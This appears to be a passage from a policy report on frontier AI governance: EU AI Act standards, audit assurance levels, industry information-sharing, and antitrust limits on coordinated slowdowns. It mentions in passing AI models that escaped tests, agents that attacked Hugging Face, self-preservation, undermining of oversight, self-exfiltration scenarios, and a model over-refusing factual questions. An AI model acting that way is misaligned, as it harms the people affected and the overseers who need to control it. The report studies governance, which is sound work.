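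These measures probably saved time, but they reduced the influence of outsiders. The enquiry is the only stage where people can comment without belonging to their national standards body (European Trade Union Confederation [ETUC], 2025). Under the faster procedure, a good comment might not change the version that companies use first. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and other serious side effects. CEN-CENELEC calls the measures exceptional and temporary.

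The EU also gave the committee more time by postponing the rules that the standards support. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, more than three years after the Commission's original request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, and says that providers who follow it will get a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. EN 18286 is closer to the Act's purposes, but it still mainly covers how a company organises its work, because that is what Article 17 regulates.

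### Do these standards reach frontier models?

European standards bodies' work on AI mostly doesn't cover frontier models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Commission's request to JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, which include the frontier models, the EU relies on a separate Code of Practice.

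Frontier developers may still feel an indirect effect. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model will have to meet the high-risk rules, and to do so it may have to ask the developer for information about the model. A frontier developer that sells such a tool itself will also have to meet the rules. But JTC 21 is not writing standards on whether a model can deceive its developer or help to train its successor without supervision.

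A formal standard for these dangers could also be out of date by the time it is finished. If it took as long as EN 18286, developers would probably have replaced the models the committee had in mind several times by then.

### Who sits on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, compiled its own list of 143 members, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who said they were involved.

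| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones, but most European companies had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. The report doesn't name OpenAI or Anthropic among the companies it found there. So the large technology companies were well represented, but some of the companies that know most about frontier models may not have been. This is less surprising because the committee wasn't asked to write standards for those models.

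The list is incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts took part, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number above 300. The group could not confirm every person's membership, although several of its sources thought the list looked accurate.

In its first response, in January 2025, the Commission accepted that industry supplied most of the participants. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and said that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws. A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21 had sent to its members in March 2025.

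These findings may conflict partly because consultants were classified differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as industry, but some may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. If all 24 consultants were counted as independent instead, industry's share of the group's list would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. Outsiders can't check this explanation, because consultants don't have to say publicly who is paying them and the questionnaire results are on an internal platform.

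Member counts can also understate or overstate influence. Large companies can join the national standards body in every country where they have a branch, and those bodies hold the votes on JTC 21. Civil society groups with official EU recognition can take part in the discussions but can't vote. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making similar points, which looked like consensus, but they all had the same manager. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which drew on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral, also found unbalanced participation and influence.

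But groups representing small firms and workers also lead parts of the committee's work. Small Business Standards leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, but they don't draft the standards.

### Expertise and capture

The Commission argues that turning a law into technical requirements takes people with industry experience, and that companies should have a central role because they are the main users of those requirements. It also rejected a proposal to hold committee members to the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee would lose expertise it badly needs.

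This argument is probably stronger for frontier AI than for most of what JTC 21 does. Hundreds of companies know how to test a hiring tool, but only a few have trained a frontier model or watched thousands of its agents work inside their own systems. Without their help, a committee might choose a test that models easily recognise as a test, or require a safeguard that developers have already found useless. Some of this knowledge appears in system cards and in reports from the Frontier Model Forum, but the developers decide what to include.

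Critics worry about regulatory capture, where the organisations a rule is meant to restrain come to control it. This can happen without bad faith. Shrishak explains that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company can offer its existing internal policy as a starting point. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Frontier developers already have detailed safety frameworks they can submit, while university departments and consumer groups normally don't.

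Capture could also make a standard too strict. A developer that already runs an expensive test loses nothing if the standard requires it, while a smaller rival might not be able to afford the test. Asawa and Gonzalez raised this difficulty about safety advice from frontier companies in general.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 gives some evidence for both sides. According to an expert who worked on the international and European committees, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt the standard unchanged. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international version was also the European editor for the same subject. Hallensleben and others objected that the standard dealt with organisations, while the AI Act dealt with products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

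So the companies strongly influenced the starting point but didn't get the result they reportedly wanted. The same expert said nobody had challenged the international definition of risk until people had to compare it with a law. This suggests that company expertise is less dangerous when a committee has to satisfy a text written outside it and someone else decides whether it has. But the argument delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected such delays suited the large companies, which prefer international standards.

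A committee for frontier models would give the developers more bargaining power than they have on JTC 21. When one of 300 experts refuses to share what they know, someone else can usually fill the gap, but the committee may have no other source if one of five developers refuses. Under consensus rules, a few companies could also hold up a requirement by strongly objecting to it. But the developers compete with one another, and a company that is ahead on some safeguard may be glad to tell the committee what its rivals could be doing.

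Standards bodies can also get the knowledge without giving the companies control of the text. Developers could present evidence and comment on drafts while other people write and vote. Former employees and embedded evaluators know much about how the companies work, though confidentiality agreements limit what they can say. None of these people would know as much as current staff, but a committee can ask for evidence that a model is safe without knowing how to build one.

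Disclosure should be easier to agree on than exclusion, because a rule that made members publish their employers and clients would not keep any expert out. Even the Commission currently has no record of members' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission says it would first have to assess how more openness would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards. It also argues that the public's right to see harmonised standards, which the EU's highest court upheld in 2024, begins only when the Official Journal cites them. By that reasoning, the record of how the committee wrote a standard remains a club good even after the standard itself becomes a public good. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency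 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Standards for the auditors

A standard can also cover how evaluators check a company. This avoids part of the dilemma, because evaluators know more than developers about how to run an independent evaluation.

NPR reports that SecureBio applied AEF-1, the voluntary standard on minimum conditions for evaluations, to its test of OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, so SecureBio narrowed its assessment, but it then got only four. The standard let readers see how far the test fell short, but it gave SecureBio no power to insist on more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

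*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system. Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and compares its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

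The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. These are separate from the three Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what an evaluator can see.

| Level | What the auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
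| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

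Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all of its internal agents. At AAL-1, the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitoring and test it on one system. At AAL-4, the highest, the auditor would also have to confirm that the company wasn't running agents it hadn't disclosed. That could mean accounting for all the company's computing power, which an auditor can't yet do reliably without seeing many of its secrets. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and donors to fund research that would make the two highest levels possible.

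Practice has changed since the paper appeared. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to have several features of AAL-2, because it lets METR study the company as a whole. OpenAI's arrangements look closer to AAL-1 because the company selects more of what evaluators see, although Apollo's work on monitoring goes beyond a single model. Both comparisons are inexact, and METR's terms for access and publication address only part of what an assurance level covers.

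The work also covers a narrower range of dangers than Brundage and colleagues propose. They want auditing as a whole to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. METR, Apollo and Transluce focus mostly on unintended behaviour. Strong assurance about one of these areas would provide little assurance about the other three.

The paper recommends that every audit state the assumptions behind its conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse if any of them stops being true. This would have helped with GPT-5.5, whose safeguards OpenAI changed after the UK AI Security Institute tested them. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to be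 honest, somewhat as repeat measurements did in Gujarat.

Outsiders can evidently write a detailed proposal for auditing with the help of people who have left the frontier companies. None of the paper's 48 authors lists a frontier developer as an affiliation, but Brundage was at OpenAI when he, Askell and Hadfield wrote about cooperation in 2019. Several have a stake in the proposal, though, because they work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably get more work and more access if developers adopted it. A committee of evaluators could be captured too, and might demand more auditing than the benefits justify.

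Ajeya Cotra's objection that there are no settled methods yet for auditing AI also applies here. Assurance levels would at least require auditors to say how much they had taken on trust. But a label such as AAL-2 could also make an uncertain judgement look like a measurement, especially to a customer who reads only the label.

Auditors also need criteria to audit against, and where no outside standard for frontier models exists, they often have to use the developer's own safety framework. When Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it also removed a promise that an auditor could have checked.

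## Can rival companies cooperate on safety?

Rival developers can cooperate on safety by agreeing on a standard, warning each other about new attacks, testing each other's models or slowing down together. American developers already exchange warnings, and two of them have tested each other's models. Slowing down together is much harder, partly because an agreement to do so could be illegal in the United States.

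### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale and have a proven commitment to safety. Of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, only SpaceXAI isn't a member. No Chinese or European developer is a member either.

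In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and who might be behind them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

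Sharing is voluntary, so each member decides what to report. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, and the Frontier Model Forum believes this helped them make their models safer. But the Forum's update gives no figures and no example of an attack that a warning stopped. The Forum has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but it could still publish the number of warnings and how quickly members acted on them. Models from several companies escaped from tests in 2026. An early warning from one developer might have helped the others, but outsiders don't know whether any developer gave one.

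Members also cooperate against adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. The article *Frontier Model Forum*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began pooling their detection methods in April 2026. They have a safety reason to do this, because the copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards, as the Forum's director explained to Congress in Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*. But the companies also lose customers to copies, so this cooperation is weak evidence that they would cooperate on safety measures that lose them money.

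The Frontier Model Forum publishes some of its work. Its *Publications* page lists five technical reports and 18 shorter briefs up to July 2026. The technical reports cover tests for dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessments and cyber risks.

More recently, the Forum drafted a common scale for grading jailbreaks, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes. It gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

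- how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to find

The combined scores give a rating from low to critical. The extra capability matters most, because a jailbreak that only helps with attacks anyone can already buy on the black market adds little danger. For the same reason, a jailbreak that scores 3 today could score 0 in two years. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. If members adopt the scale, they will at least be able to agree on which warnings are urgent.

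### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also pays for outside research through its AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Fund began its first round of grants in April 2024 and announced new recipients in December 2025. In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations.

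This money is useful to a university group, since it would pay for about 20 computing contracts like the one behind *Deep Ignorance*. But METR raised commitments of about seven times as much in six months, and the money is only about 0.001 per cent of what four of the Forum's members expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The grants' effects are also hard to judge, because research takes years to have an influence and the Forum hasn't published a study of them.

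### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They used the ordinary developer interface, with some outer safeguards switched off, and published their findings in August.

| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
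| Subjects | Sycophancy, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Obeying the right instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
| Better results | o3 and o4-mini were about as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, or better | Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse | Claude resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 per cent of questions on one kind of factual test |

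Neither company's models did best on everything. On the factual tests, Claude often declined to answer when it was unsure, while OpenAI's models answered more questions but got more of them wrong. A company that tested only its own models might have thought its trade-off between refusals and errors was normal.

The exercise had limits. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the exercise covered only models already on sale, so any problem it found had already reached the public. Each company had also designed its tests around its own models, which could make a rival's models look worse. Each also had a reason to be polite, since the other was about to judge it.

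Neither company appears to have published a second round. Both have since turned to outside evaluators, who can examine unreleased models without exposing one company's secrets to another. That is probably better for work that needs deep access. But rivals understand frontier models better than most evaluators do, and they could repeat the 2025 exercise on each new public model with no special access beyond the relaxed safeguards.

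### Commitments among Chinese developers

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments issued by the AI Industry Alliance of China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the commitments cover compliance, transparency and control. The companies promised to test their models for dangers before release, set up safety teams and protect their data. Western companies had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul earlier that year.

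The alliance works closely with a research academy under China's industry ministry, so the state is more involved in these commitments than in the Forum's agreement. They are still voluntary, and no independent body has publicly compared the signatories' conduct with their promises. No agreement links the Chinese companies to the Forum. A report of a jailbreak that works on models from both countries could therefore reach six American companies through the Forum but none of the Chinese ones.

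### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Under the "per se rule", courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

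Under US antitrust law, a safety rationale doesn't automatically justify an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. So a developer would struggle to defend a slowdown agreed with rivals by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

Felstead works through the main ways in which developers could cooperate. His analysis implies roughly the following risks.

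| What rivals do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about flaws and incidents | Low | Doesn't affect price or output |
| Share test methods, or test each other's public models | Low | Ordinary joint research |
| Give each other access to unreleased models | Moderate | May reveal what a rival plans to sell and when |
| Exchange prices, release dates or customer data | High | Makes it easier to collude, even without a formal agreement |
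| Let each company specialise in a different market | High | Divides the market |
| Agree to delay releases or stop training | High | Limits output |

The risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead takes four designs from Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing, in which every developer stops similar work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

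1. Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This is low risk because there is no agreement.
2. The companies sign a contract to pause. This is the riskiest design.
3. Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to stop. This is still risky, because one company's failed test would limit another's output, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better defence.
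4. A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

OpenAI's founding charter raises a similar problem. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful rival that is close to building human-level AI. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it could hardly assist a rival without that rival's consent. Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might count as an illegal agreement.

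He expects courts to uphold most safety cooperation if anyone challenges it, but he worries that companies won't risk a legal challenge. That is plausible for access to unreleased models, but the Forum's members have been exchanging jailbreaks since 2025, so fear of the law hasn't prevented the low-risk exchanges.

### Why few competitors make it harder

A small group of companies can cooperate on safety more easily than a large one, but it can also collude more easily. If five out of 50 companies make an agreement, customers can switch to one of the other 45, but if those five are the whole frontier, customers have no other frontier company to switch to.

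The guidelines on cooperation between competitors that the American antitrust agencies withdrew in December 2024 show the problem. They included "safety zones", within which the agencies presumed that cooperation was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could take its place. With five frontier developers, two could work together because three would remain outside, but a project with three members would leave only two and fall outside the zone. A project that included every developer, as safety usually requires, could never qualify.

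The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 still offers some protection. Under the Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government in advance owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, rather than the usual triple damages. For example, a group of companies that cost 10 million subscribers $20 each would owe $200 million instead of $600 million. The Act probably covers shared test methods, but it excludes agreements that restrict what members may sell.

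Felstead would amend the Act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, as long as they are transparent, temporary and open to review. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 law that let companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Congress would have to pass both changes. The agencies could issue new guidelines more quickly, or the Justice Department could review a particular plan in advance, but neither step would stop a private plaintiff from suing.

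The companies have kept asking for clarity. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections for sharing information, and a month later Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what antitrust and export control law permits. Companies later asked for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their businesses from competitors.

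### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

The request followed Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to cooperate in slowing its progress so that safety measures could catch up. Amodei also pledged in the essay to admit embedded evaluators. He wanted the government to mediate the talks or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

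Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start providing assurance about safety. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Chinese state media saw the essay as a response to Chinese competition, partly because it also argued for widening America's lead. *China Daily* objected that a global safety framework without China wouldn't be global.

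Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make these products. The plaintiffs accept that a company has the right to slow down on its own, but they object to an agreement among rivals to do so, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026). In the complaint, they trace the alleged coordination to a July statement by senior employees of several developers.

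The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. Several executives praised an essay, but praise isn't a commitment to delay anything, and courts don't treat companies in a small market as conspirators merely for following one another's lead. Still, the suit shows that companies can be sued over very little. A signed agreement with dates and limits would be much easier to challenge in court, but the companies would need one to trust each other.

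The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to a pause. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up supports his point about measurement, because it ranged from about 1.3 to 3. If an agreement had capped the speedup at 1.5, METR couldn't have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but companies could still speed up by using that power more efficiently.

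### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The administration's complaint about moats is partly right. If the leading companies slowed down together, each could spend less on keeping up with the others, while customers would wait longer for better models. Officials who allowed this would have to take the companies' word that safety was the reason. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 describes the companies' later request as a broad exemption.

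But a slowdown would also help any competitor that didn't take part. If the leaders were six months ahead and cut their pace in half, a competitor that continued at full speed would catch up in a year. Makers of open-weight models and Chinese developers would be the most likely to benefit, and ChinaTalk discussed whether Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot would slow down too. The leaders' position would be secure only if the government also held back everyone else. The objection is therefore much stronger against a slowdown that binds newcomers than against one that binds only its members. But a slowdown that binds only its members is less likely to last, because each member would see its lead shrink.

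### No shared plan for an emergency

Companies could prepare together for a disaster without slowing down. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and include little on how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. One example is a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but can't improve itself. No framework specifies who should then do what. The people responsible might have to discuss it for the first time during the crisis, without knowing how anyone else was reasoning.

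Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Preparation is a public good, so companies have too little reason to pay for it. They also prefer vague plans, which leave them free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. He also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough together to avert a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

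Uncertainty about what other companies will do also makes cooperation less likely. Suppose a dangerous attack can be stopped only if five developers all restrict their models, and each will do so only if it expects the rest to. If a developer thinks each of the other four is 80 per cent likely to act, and that they decide independently, it will put the chance that all four act at 41 per cent. If it thinks each is 95 per cent likely to act, that chance rises to 81 per cent. Seeing each other's plans could therefore make developers much more likely to cooperate, even if their motives stay the same.

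Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a remedy. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for each one. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and they could lose a deposit if they failed to act as promised.

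The registry would avoid some antitrust risk, because companies would file their plans with an authority instead of negotiating them with rivals. It would be weakest when a plan hurt the company that filed it. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause was such a plan, and only the deposit would have made it costly to withdraw. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

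### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident threatened every American company that ran a nuclear plant, including those with good safety records, because another serious accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry. Before the year was over, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own members. Rees (1994) titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger.

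INPO regularly sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. Some of the team work at other companies' plants, so they know what good practice looks like. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff and grades the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare with everyone else's. Grades also affect what a company pays to the industry's mutual insurer. The operators own the insurer together, so they all share the cost of one plant's carelessness.

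Embarrassment and insurance didn't always get companies to improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's management to its board, and the top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator, whose power to shut plants down gave companies a good reason to listen to INPO.

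American reactors became considerably more reliable after 1979. The government also tightened its rules in those years, so nobody can say precisely how much of the improvement was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Most operators were regional monopolies, which also helped, because they lost nothing by teaching another company how to run a safer plant.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

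In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American chemical trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. But they assessed their own progress, no outsider inspected them, and the association didn't expel those that fell behind.

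King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories have to file with the government, covering about 3,600 facilities and 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their method had three steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a tonne of a very poisonous substance counted for more than a tonne of a mild one.
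2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its industry and year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that level.
3. They compared how quickly the scores of members and non-members improved.

Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others of their size in the same industry. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. A company with a poor record could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

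The programme may have done better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that it substantially reduced them at members' plants. The two results are compatible because a company has more reason to follow the code on accidents, even if nobody checks. An explosion destroys the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. For AI, this suggests that voluntary cooperation will work better against theft of a company's models than against harm to people who aren't its customers.

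### Which industry does AI resemble?

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Dozens | Well over 100 | About five in the United States |
| One company's disaster hurts the rest | Strongly | Somewhat | Increasingly |
| Competition for customers | Little | Strong | Very strong |
| Inspection | Teams that included other companies' staff | None in the programme's first decade | Outside evaluators at some companies |
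| Penalty for poor safety | Higher insurance costs, pressure from peers, shutdown by the regulator | None from the programme | Mostly bad publicity |

There are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators, and they are beginning to share a reputation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, ChinaTalk described public anger at AI companies in general. But the developers compete at least as hard as chemical companies and have more valuable secrets. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks inside its research department, even if they might notice many safety problems.

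Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a body that could do some of INPO's work. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had discussed it before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). They had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), but now hope to launch the body without it by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

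A standards body has a legal advantage, because the law on joint research also applies the rule of reason to organisations that write standards. But this protection covers the organisation, not the companies that take part. It also applies only if the organisation's procedures are open and balance different interests, so three rivals meeting privately wouldn't qualify.

The companies are modeling the new authority on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. A government agency oversees FINRA and approves its rules, and the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. If the new authority expelled a developer for poor safety, the developer could keep selling its models.

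## What pressure can employees, watchdogs, insurers and customers apply?

Employees can penalize a careless developer by leaving or speaking out, watchdogs by embarrassing it, and insurers and customers by refusing to do business with it, even if they can't shut it down. Each kind of pressure works only if the company needs something it can't easily get elsewhere.

### Staff who are hard to replace

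Employees at a frontier developer showed their power most clearly in a dispute over who should run the company. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. No company could replace nearly all of its staff at once, and Altman returned.

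Safety researchers have much less leverage on their own. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained in the summer of 2024. He described the departures as people "individually giving up". Jan Leike, one of those who left, complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI shut the team down the same week.

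Concentration gives these researchers some leverage but also limits it. A company that loses them may strengthen a competitor, so it has a reason to keep them happy. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic. But very few employers have frontier models to work on, so a researcher with a reputation for causing trouble has few other places to go. Anyone who resigns also stops learning what happens inside the company.

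### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees got OpenAI to change its exit agreements, which had included non-disparagement terms forbidding former employees to criticise the company. Kokotajlo said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise it. In May 2024, as the terms came under public scrutiny, OpenAI voided them for all current and former employees, a spokesperson said in The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The company later told senators that it would still enforce agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other (NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*).

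The senators sent their letters in July and August, so the letters can't have caused a decision made in May. Pressure from former employees and the press is the more likely cause.

Employees can also reveal things that companies would not publish. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date, despite concerns among its staff. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

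### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 by the next day.

The letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026), argues that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this helped the letter attract support because people could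 sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act.

*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, Meta declined to comment, and Google had not yet responded.

The letter is hard to count as employees pressuring their employers, because it asked nothing of the companies and its signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, another developer, added a comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing such tools before the government got involved. The letter did show that concern was widespread inside the companies, and probably made it easier for executives to propose slowing down together, as Amodei did six weeks later.

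### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, one of the outside investigators.

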